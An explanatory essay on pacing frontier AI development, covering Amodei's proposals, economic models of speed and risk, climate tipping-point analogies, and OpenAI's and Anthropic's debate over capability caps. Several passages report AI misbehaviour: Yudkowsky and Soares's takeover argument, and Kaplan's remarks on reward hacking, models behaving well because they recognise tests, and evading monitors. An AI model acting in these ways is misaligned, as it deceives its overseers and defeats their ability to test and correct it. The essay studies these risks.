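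Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation.

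Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the September essay, but governments were less receptive. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. These events fit both Christiano's prediction that weaker systems would give warning and Yudkowsky's prediction that governments might not act on it.

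Some critics accept the need for pacing but object to the people in charge of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is a recipe for the worst outcomes, but he questions whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The lawmakers chiefly responsible for three state AI safety laws are more willing to start with the companies. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), asks the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately and to cooperate until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

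### What to do with the extra time

Slowing down helps only if people can use the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the idea first attracted wide attention, because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them how alignment fails. Amodei believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. The other uses he has in mind for the time, according to the Indian Express, include more careful operations, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

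The value of a delay depends on what people can learn during it. Suppose, for example, that a technology is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. At full scale, over the next ten years, it would produce 10 units of benefit a year if it is beneficial and 8 units of harm a year if it is harmful. People cannot scale it back once they have scaled it up. They can go to full scale at once, or they can first spend a year either waiting or using it at a tenth of full scale, and then decide whether to go further. The table gives the average benefit, minus harm, over the ten years.

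| When people learn whether it is harmful | Full scale at once | Wait a year | A tenth of full scale for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year, even without using it | 10 | 45 | 41.5 |
| Within a year, but only by using it | 10 | 9 | 41.5 |
| Not within a year | 10 | 9 | 9.1 |

If Amodei is right, AI was close to the bottom row in 2023, when a delay would have meant losing a year of benefits and learning little. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly argues that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it.

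This answer is more convincing for alignment research than for law. Legislators did not need highly capable models to hire experts, set up an agency or decide who would have the power to stop a dangerous project. A slower pace after 2023 would have given them more time to do so. Amodei would presumably reply that they would have wasted the time, since he recalls how hard it was to persuade most policymakers that AI called for anything more than a hands-off approach.

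### A speed limit that adapts

Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists, turn this kind of reasoning into a theory of regulation. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale it up, and can never scale it back down. The firm and a regulator both learn about the technology as it scales up and as time passes. Scaling up to learn more risks locking in a harmful technology, while waiting to learn more delays the gains from a beneficial one.

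The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too willing to take risks because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes some of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how reckless it is.

An adaptive speed limit deals with this by capping how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out how it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows now and what it may learn later. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap without paying anything. Good news lets the regulator raise the cap sooner, and bad news leads it to hold the cap where it is.

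Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem states that no policy offers society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator's own choice, so that is the most any policy can guarantee. The speed limit guarantees that much. A firm that always goes as fast as the limit allows follows the regulator's own path. A firm that goes more slowly must have learned something worrying or expect that it might. Since the firm is less cautious than society, any reason good enough to hold it back is good enough for society too.

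The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is then the only one that a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. A policy that paid the firm to move closer to the limit might offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later do better to stop paying and let a worried firm hold back.

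Neither theorem implies that the limit should be low, because the regulator's own path may be fast if it would learn little by waiting. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so a regulator who knew more about the firm might do better with a different policy. The model also assumes a single firm and perfect enforcement, so it leaves out the race that worries the letter's signatories. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

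In the basic model, harm depends on the scale the technology reaches, not on how fast it gets there. If a harmful technology were certain to reach full scale, scaling it up slowly would only postpone the damage. Slowness helps because it gives people time to find out that they should stop. The basic model therefore justifies caution, but it doesn't show that speed matters when the endpoint is held fixed.

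An extension that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe passes the test. In it, a harmful technology can become beneficial over time as people develop safety measures and pass laws, though this may take longer at larger scales. Going slowly then reduces the harm even if the technology ends up at the same scale, because more protections are in place by then. This extension is much closer to Amodei's argument, and the adaptive speed limit is still the best policy in the worst case.

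Koh and Sanguanmoo agree with Amodei that the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, since more powerful models have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because in Koh and Sanguanmoo's own model a regulator has to act before it knows whether the technology is harmful. Going ahead may have been a bad decision given what was known in 2023, even though it turned out well.

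### Promises between rivals

No regulator can limit the pace of AI development in both the United States and China, so they would have to rely on each other's promises. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* why states cannot trust such promises when power is shifting rapidly. A state that is about to become much stronger would like to avoid a war by promising not to exploit its future strength, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even though war is wasteful for both.

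The condition is simple to derive. Let everything the two states will ever divide be worth 1, and suppose that war destroys a fraction d of it and gives the rest to the winner. The declining state would win with probability p now and p − s in the next period. A gain in the next period is worth δ times as much as the same gain now. Fighting now gives the declining state p(1 − d). If it waits, the rising state can secure δ(1 − p + s)(1 − d) for itself by fighting in the next period, so no believable promise can leave the declining state with more than the remainder. It does better to fight now if

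p(1 − d) + δ(1 − p + s)(1 − d) > 1.

When δ is close to 1, this reduces to s > d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a shift of more than 25 percentage points within one period makes peace impossible.

A slower shift of the same size can preserve peace. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60 to 20 percent, war would again destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and gains lose 5 percent of their value for each year of delay. If the fall happens at once, no promise can prevent a war. If it takes more than about four years, the rising state can hand over enough of the disputed benefits along the way to make waiting worthwhile for the declining state. The endpoint is the same in both cases, so in this model the war results from the speed of the shift.

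The statistical evidence is less clear about the effect of speed. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson estimated expected shifts in the balance of power between states and found that larger ones were associated with a higher risk of war. This supports Powell's mechanism, but their estimates do not separate the speed of a shift from its size, so they cannot show that the same shift would have been safer if it had happened more slowly.

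If recursive self-improvement could give one country a decisive lead within months, Powell's condition might apply to AI. Amodei argues that US companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese companies keep advancing, and that a wider US lead over the next three to five years could make it easier to negotiate limits. Under Powell's model, this plan carries a danger because a widening lead is itself a shift in power, which gives a country that expects to fall behind a reason to act first. Amodei's suggestion to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons, fits the model better, since neither side would gain much power by cheating. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would come later and would be much harder to trust. The two countries would need to believe each other's promises of restraint before slowing down, but those promises are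 harder to believe while progress is fast.

### The cost of changing jobs

Workers also need time to adapt. Amodei expects AI to change the economy far faster than earlier technologies did, and hopes that policy can allow more time to adapt by slowing job losses.

Speed could matter here because ordinary turnover can absorb only a slow decline in jobs. Suppose an occupation will lose half its jobs, and 4 percent of its workers retire or leave by choice each year. If the number of jobs falls by 3 percent a year, the change takes about 23 years and employers don't have to dismiss anyone. If it falls by 20 percent a year, the change takes about three years, and four out of five of the lost jobs belong to people who wanted to keep them. Dismissals begin once the annual decline exceeds 4 percent, so that threshold acts much like a critical rate.

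The usual evidence that rapid change is harmful comes from the China Shock, the surge in Chinese exports that followed China's opening to world trade. In *The China Shock*, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2016) reported that the American labour markets most exposed to Chinese competition adjusted remarkably slowly, with wages and labour force participation staying low and unemployment staying high for at least a decade after the shock began.

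This shows that workers and places can take a long time to adjust, but not how much less they would have suffered if the same imports had arrived over forty years. Some towns depended so heavily on a single industry that they might have declined however slowly the imports arrived. And when adjustment takes more than a decade, delaying AI by a year or two would do little for displaced workers. They would probably gain more from some of the other policies Amodei proposes, such as insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for employers to keep their staff, neither of which requires slowing AI down.

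## The case that faster progress lowers total risk

Waiting for safeguards to improve is risky because several countries already have nuclear weapons and laboratories can already engineer pathogens. Slower invention would remove neither danger. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, base their argument for faster progress on this point. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

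Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They leave out natural causes, for which one estimate puts the risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. They ask how the pace of technology affects the chance that a man-made catastrophe ever happens, however far in the future.

### Counting risk by level

State risk builds up with each month spent at a given level of technology. Suppose that all risk is of this kind, so that the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed r(A), civilisation spends dA/r(A) years between level A and level A + dA. Adding up the hazard over dates therefore gives the same total as adding it up over levels and dividing by speed:

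cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A)/r(A)] dA.

Doubling the speed over some range of levels halves the risk of that range and leaves the rest alone.

For example, suppose technology has to pass through three stages before it reaches a safe state. Each lasts 50 years at the present speed, and the hazard rates are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.25, which gives a 22 percent chance of catastrophe. If civilisation gets through the first stage in 25 years, the chance falls to 20 percent.

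People alive at the time might reach the opposite conclusion, because the dangerous middle stage would begin 25 years sooner. The chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years would rise from about 5 to almost 10 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this consequence, and note in their 2025 slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

The gain also depends on all later developments coming sooner. If the middle stage began 25 years early but still ended on its original date, the cumulative risk would rise from 0.25 to 0.30.

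If technology stopped advancing, the hazard rate would stay constant. At 0.1 percent a year, civilisation would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, but almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Returning to an earlier level of technology would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

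### Why the danger might pass

Faster progress lowers total risk only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit thought that humanity was living through a uniquely dangerous period that it might outlast, which philosophers now call the time of perils. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their simplest model gives no reason to believe this, so they add the economic argument that richer societies pay more for safety.

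In the fuller model, the level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a fraction x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α x^β, where α and β are positive, so better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. But because β is greater than α, a society that kept its consumption constant and put every gain into safety could lower the hazard rate.

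Whether the planner does enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner weighs the benefit of a small percentage increase in consumption against the damage from the extra risk. That damage is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future. If γ is greater than 1, the benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer while the value of the future levels off, so the planner has to keep cutting the hazard rate to keep benefit and damage in balance. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard rate does not fall fast enough and catastrophe is certain in the end.

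The hazard rate then rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and pollution is a familiar example. The result holds for any discount rate, so the planner does not have to be especially far-sighted.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set γ at 1.5, growth at 2 percent a year and today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year. In the simulation, the hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now at a little under 0.2 percent, and civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onwards. Most of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because under their formula the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year.

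They then suppose that technology advances ten years overnight. The hazard rate immediately rises by about 22 percent, but civilisation skips a decade of exposure. Cumulative risk falls by about 0.011, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

This gain is small for a decade of progress because leaping ahead ten years avoids at most ten years of risk. By the same arithmetic, pausing progress for a year would lower the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points, so even on these numbers a pause would be worthwhile if it reduced some other risk by more than that. The numbers are illustrative, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of them to make the curve easy to see.

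The philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model tied risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, according to the *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*. The newer model ties the hazard rate directly to technology, and its authors believe this answers his objection.

A second objection is harder to answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that a transformative AI's values might become locked in before people realise how dangerous it is. People might then never take the precautions they could afford.

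### When moving is the danger

Transition risk comes from moving to a new level of technology instead of staying at an old one. Someone who switches on an AI system with unknown abilities takes this kind of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent it by letting the hazard rate rise with speed to the power ζ (zeta). The time spent on a given stretch of progress is proportional to 1/r, so the risk of the whole stretch is proportional to

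r^ζ × 1/r = r^(ζ − 1).

Doubling the speed multiplies this risk by 2^(ζ − 1).

| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Risk of the stretch at double speed | Risk of the stretch at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |
| 1 | × 2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 0.5 |

Much of the dispute about speed depends on whether ζ is above or below 1. If it is exactly 1, two experiments carry the same combined risk whether they run together or one after the other. It would be below 1 if precautions for one experiment also protected against the other, and above 1 if the same few safety researchers had to watch both, which is roughly what Amodei and the signatories of the July 2026 letter fear. Because ζ is an assumption of the model, the model cannot show which is true of AI.

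Popular versions of the argument often assume what they need to show. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps to develop, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to danger. This is correct if the danger comes from the time spent at each step, but hurrying might not help at all if the danger comes from taking the step. Aschenbrenner is more cautious about AI than the essay's conclusion, since the essay reports his warning that an international race through an intelligence explosion would create extreme risks.

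Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Let a be the state risk of a stretch at the present speed and b its transition risk. If the speed changes by a factor r, the total becomes

a/r + b r^(ζ − 1).

When ζ is 1 or less, going faster always lowers this total. When ζ is greater than 1, the total is lowest at r = [a/((ζ − 1)b)]^(1/ζ). Suppose ζ is 2, the state risk is 0.02 and the transition risk is 0.08. Halving the present speed lowers the total from 0.10 to 0.08, but halving it again brings the total back to 0.10. If the two risks were swapped, the safest speed would be twice the present one.

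The safest growth rate may therefore be finite, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant in a passage from the December 2025 version of their paper that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. It is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. Below that rate, they conclude, faster growth brings both higher consumption and lower risk. This doesn't support growing faster than the safest rate. 2PM nevertheless concludes that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. The quoted passage doesn't justify that, because it is not unusual to assume that the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to speed.

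### Russian roulette

The economist Chad Jones has developed the best-known models in which ζ equals 1. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each proportional improvement in technology is like one pull of the trigger. If doubling the level of technology carries a 1 percent risk, the risk is the same whether the doubling takes 35 years or three. Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024).

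Speed therefore has no direct effect on cumulative risk in Jones's models, and the important decision is when to stop. If γ is greater than 1, the planner develops technology up to some level and then stops permanently, because people are already rich enough that further gains are not worth the added risk. According to *AI acceleration*, Jones finds that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, although people might reasonably accept more risk if AI could help them live longer.

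### How safety policy changes the condition

A planner who can respond to danger makes speed look better. When progress speeds up and the hazard rate threatens to rise, the planner gives up more consumption to hold it down. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once the planner has begun to make such sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, as in their simulation, the limit is 5 instead of 1. Doubling the speed when ζ is 2 would then cut the risk over the stretch by about a third, rather than doubling the risk as it would without a policy response.

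Much of this improvement comes from the model's assumption that a single sacrifice of consumption reduces the risk of every experiment under way at the time by the same proportion. Halving the risk of two experiments then means roughly halving consumption for two periods if they happen in sequence, but for only one if they happen together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories there are. They concede that it is wrong for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. Testing AI models before release seems closer to the equipment, since each new AI model needs its own tests.

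The planner also reacts instantly and knows exactly how dangerous each technology is. The previous section argued that real institutions do neither, so this result cannot refute that argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, citing Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, that real policy may be far from the best available even at the usual discount rates. And until the planner starts making sacrifices for safety, the old condition applies and acceleration lowers transition risk only if ζ is below 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, that period lasts about another 25 years, though they describe the complete lack of earlier safety spending as an unappealing feature of a simple model.

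In the model, growth lowers risk largely by bringing forward the day when regulation becomes severe, so none of this is an argument against regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly distance themselves from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto might suggest that society should never sacrifice much for safety.

### Stopping and slowing down

Halting progress and slowing it can have opposite effects on risk. If all risk is transition risk, a permanent halt is the safest choice whenever ζ is greater than 0, because nobody takes another dangerous step, whereas with slower progress people still take every step eventually. If ζ is 0.5, for example, halving the speed raises the risk of each stretch of progress by 41 percent, even though stopping would remove that risk.

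State risk reverses the conclusion about stopping progress, because a halt leaves civilisation exposed forever to the dangers that already exist. Catastrophe can be certain even if progress never stops. Under the simulation's values for α, β and γ, this would happen if technology grew only in proportion to the fourth power of time. Technology would improve without limit, but society would become richer and safer too slowly to keep the cumulative risk finite.

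Slowing AI does not mean stopping it for ever, so critics of slowing cannot rely on the dangers of permanent stagnation, nor can supporters rely on the safety of a permanent halt.

### Protection on a fixed calendar

The main results assume that all technologies relevant to risk speed up together. Speeding up some and slowing others may work better than changing the overall pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest, for instance, that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more to prevent a pandemic.

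They also give a counterexample to their own argument. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the level of technology multiplied by (1 + t)^(−2), where t is the date. The second factor represents policies and tools that improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows like (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is proportional to (1 + t)^(k − 2). Its total over all time is finite if k is less than 1 and infinite if k is greater than 1. Raising k past 1 therefore lowers the chance of long-term survival to zero.

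Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1 percent a year. With k at 0.5, the hazard summed over all future time is 0.02, and civilisation has a 98 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. With k at 1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but too slowly for the sum to stay finite. The chance of catastrophe is about 17 percent within a century and passes 50 percent after about 1,270 years.

The problem is easiest to see at a single level of technology. The slow path reaches ten times the starting level after 99 years, when better protection has reduced the danger by a factor of 10,000. The fast path gets there in less than four years, when protection has reduced the danger by a factor of only about 22. The fast path passes that level about 65 times as fast, but with protection about 460 times weaker, so the risk incurred in passing it is about seven times as great.

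This is close to Amodei's argument. If AI speeds up safety research and lawmaking as much as everything else, protection depends on the level of technology and the case for speed holds. His opponents need to show that protection has to wait for elections, court cases or years of experience, in which case the counterexample applies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. For AI, a short failure might be enough, since it could lead to an irreversible mistake during takeoff.

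### Passing a critical level briefly

Climate science has a similar argument for getting through danger quickly, because a system that responds slowly may survive briefly passing a critical level. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) studies how far and for how long the temperature can exceed such a level before the damage becomes irreversible.

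Let h be the height of the overshoot divided by the distance between the critical level and the temperature at which the climate finally settles. Let T be the time spent above the critical level, and τ the system's response time. For an overshoot that rises and falls symmetrically, the system recovers if

h < 16(τ/T)².

Duration therefore matters more than height. An overshoot that lasts twice as long must be a quarter as high to be safe, whereas one that is twice as high only needs to last about 29 percent less time.

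Ritchie and colleagues applied this to a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, with a critical level of 4 °C of warming. When warming peaked at 5 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, the current fell from 9 million to 2 million cubic metres a second and did not recover. When warming peaked at 6 °C but settled within 1,150 years, the current weakened and then recovered.

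Systems that respond quickly can exceed their critical level for much less time without tipping. In the same study, warming that peaked at 3.5 °C and took 350 years to settle destroyed a model ice cap but spared the Amazon rainforest, because the warming never reached the forest's critical level. Warming that peaked at 5 °C and settled within 120 years spared the ice cap and destroyed the forest. The best path therefore depends on which system is at stake, and keeping an overshoot short does not make up for a high peak when the system responds within years.

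Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *ESD Ideas*, extended the calculation to a wider set of climate systems. If warming rose to 3 °C and stayed there, between 8 and 11 of them would probably tip. If it peaked at 3 °C but spent only 100 years above 1.5 °C, the most likely number would be 4. These estimates do not account for one system tipping another, and some of the overshoots may require removing carbon dioxide faster than is feasible.

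The climate result is a reason to cool the planet quickly once it is in the danger zone, not to warm it faster. Norman Steinert, who co-wrote a 2026 review of temperature overshoots, said in The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points* that limiting their duration is arguably even more important than limiting their peak, but that a higher peak also makes a long overshoot more likely. Warm-water coral reefs may have almost no time left. Their critical level is about 1.2 °C of warming and the world has already warmed by about 1.4 °C, so they will survive on a meaningful scale only if warming falls very quickly to about 1 °C or below.

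## The case that size matters more than speed

Many limits in the natural world are temperatures. Coral reefs are dying because the sea has become too warm for them, and people have a limit too. The body constantly produces heat, and in very hot weather it can lose that heat only by evaporating sweat. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, calculated that this stops working at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, the reading of a ventilated thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Beyond that, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water overheats within hours. Later experiments with young, healthy adults put the limit nearer 31 °C in humid air. A region that regularly passed the limit would be about as lethal outdoors whether it had warmed over three centuries or fifty years, because human physiology would have hardly changed in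 either case.

As the surface of the Greenland ice sheet melts, it sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts it further. Robinson, Calov and Ganopolski (2012) estimated in *Multistability and critical thresholds of the Greenland ice sheet* that beyond about 1.6 °C of global warming the ice sheet has no stable state close to its present size, though the threshold could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.2 °C. At 2 °C the ice would take tens of thousands of years to disappear, so it makes little difference whether the planet reaches 2 °C in one century or three. A small, brief overshoot of the threshold might do no lasting harm, however quickly it began.

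### Why climate targets are temperatures

The IPCC's latest assessment describes many impacts at fixed levels of warming, such as 1.5, 2 and 4 °C. This works because many regional changes, including hotter heatwaves and heavier rain, are about the same at a given level of global warming, regardless of how the world reached it. Sea level is an exception, since oceans and ice sheets take centuries or longer to respond.

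Carbon dioxide gives policy-makers another reason to focus on the level of warming rather than its rate. The warming it causes is roughly proportional to the total amount ever emitted, at about 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, so a temperature limit sets a fixed budget for total emissions. A limit of 0.1 °C per decade would instead allow about 22 billion tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world emits now. On its own, that limit would let countries emit this much indefinitely, and the planet would keep warming by 1 °C a century.

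Scientists have proposed limits on the rate of warming, usually together with a ceiling on the total. Participants at workshops in Villach and Bellagio in 1987 suggested holding warming to 0.1 °C per decade, partly because forests can shift their range only slowly. *Targets and Indicators of Climatic Change*, edited by Rijsberman and Swart and published by the Stockholm Environment Institute in 1990, combined the same rate limit with ceilings of 1 °C for low risk and 2 °C for higher risk. It also proposed limiting sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. In 1995, Germany's Advisory Council on Global Change still recommended limiting both total warming, to 2 °C, and its rate, to 0.2 °C per decade.

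International climate agreements kept the limits on total warming but not the limits on its rate. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 refers to the rate only indirectly, by calling for greenhouse gases to stabilise at a safe level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to hold warming well below 2 °C and sets no limit per decade. Human activity now warms the planet by about 0.27 °C per decade, well above both of the old rate limits.

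A speed limit would also have been hard to enforce, because natural fluctuations can hide or exaggerate a decade's warming. In 2013 the IPCC put the warming trend from 1998 to 2012 at only 0.05 °C per decade. Later corrections to the data raised that figure somewhat, but for a while warming appeared to be within the 1990 limit even as emissions reached record highs. These are good practical reasons to prefer a ceiling, but they don't show that forests can keep up with warming of 0.27 °C per decade.

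### Alignment that fails at any speed

Yudkowsky and Soares make the corresponding argument about AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding will kill everyone. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. The goals it ends up with will probably diverge from the intended ones once it has options it never had in training. Almost any such goals would give an AI far more capable than humanity a use for the resources people need to live, and it would be able to take them.

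Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can't rely on their usual trial and error to make AI safe, because every safe test involves an AI too weak to take over, and the methods have to work on one that is strong enough. If the methods fail on that one, nobody will be left to try again. Slower progress would allow more tests on weak systems, but there would still be a first system that could take over.

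The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. In its reconstruction, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more while it modified itself, and a single failure could be final.

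People who accept either argument see little value in pacing unless it leads to a halt. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Amodei for assuming that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even the best practice Anthropic has in mind is woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

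### Capping how capable AI may become

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit on AI capability itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a way to measure capability in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made the broader case for a limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They also want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control. Altman added that this limit could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

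A company could approach the first threshold as fast as it liked, but would then have to wait. If each advance in monitoring took two years, capability could rise by only one threshold every two years on average, so AI would advance no faster than safety research. In the lag model, this amounts to limiting the lag itself. Tying a cap to milestones lets people wait to see how quickly protection improves, instead of guessing in advance as they must to set a speed limit. Pachocki's reason for wanting a cap is in fact about speed, since he expects AI to accelerate research on training and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep up.

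The proposal requires a way to measure capability. Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. The logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, is lower for better models. On OpenAI's internal code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

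It is hard to decide where a cap should go. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki concedes much the same about past models. He also points out that the loss has some unknown minimum, and that as models approach it, ever smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in ability. A gap between two thresholds that looks safe could therefore be more dangerous than all the gaps before it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

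Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but objects that pretraining is only the first stage of building a model. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks, which can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The figures below are Kaplan's for OpenAI's models, as given in IT之家's Chinese news report on the article, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI developed.

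| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had already listed this drawback of the measure, but the table shows how serious it is.

Kaplan also expects a cap to change what companies do. They could manipulate the loss so that a model looks worse than it is, or rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores and pursue the wrong goals. A cap on pretraining might then make models less safe. Anthropic's automated tests found less misaligned behaviour in its larger recent models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, so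 some of that improvement may come from models behaving well because they recognise they are being tested. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also worries about companies using the wait at the cap to find better ways to train.

Others doubt that companies could compare their perplexity scores. Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different training data and tests. Kaplan would combine several measures, including the abilities of finished models, how well they evade monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies, and companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor. These objections concern the perplexity score, so a company that could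 reliably measure the capability of finished models could still agree to cap it.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, questions whether intelligence is the right thing to cap. In his model, an AI looks for useful ideas and has to test each one. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random, which succeeds with probability r. Its chance of picking a useful idea is therefore

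β + (1 − β)r.

If useful ideas are very rare, a more intelligent AI (β = 0.9) finds them up to nine times as fast as a less intelligent one (β = 0.1). If half of all ideas are useful, it is only about 1.7 times as fast. In Luuk's simulations of purely digital work, requiring outside authorisation for some steps cut the smarter agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. He concludes that restricting what AI systems may know and do is a better safeguard than limiting their intelligence.

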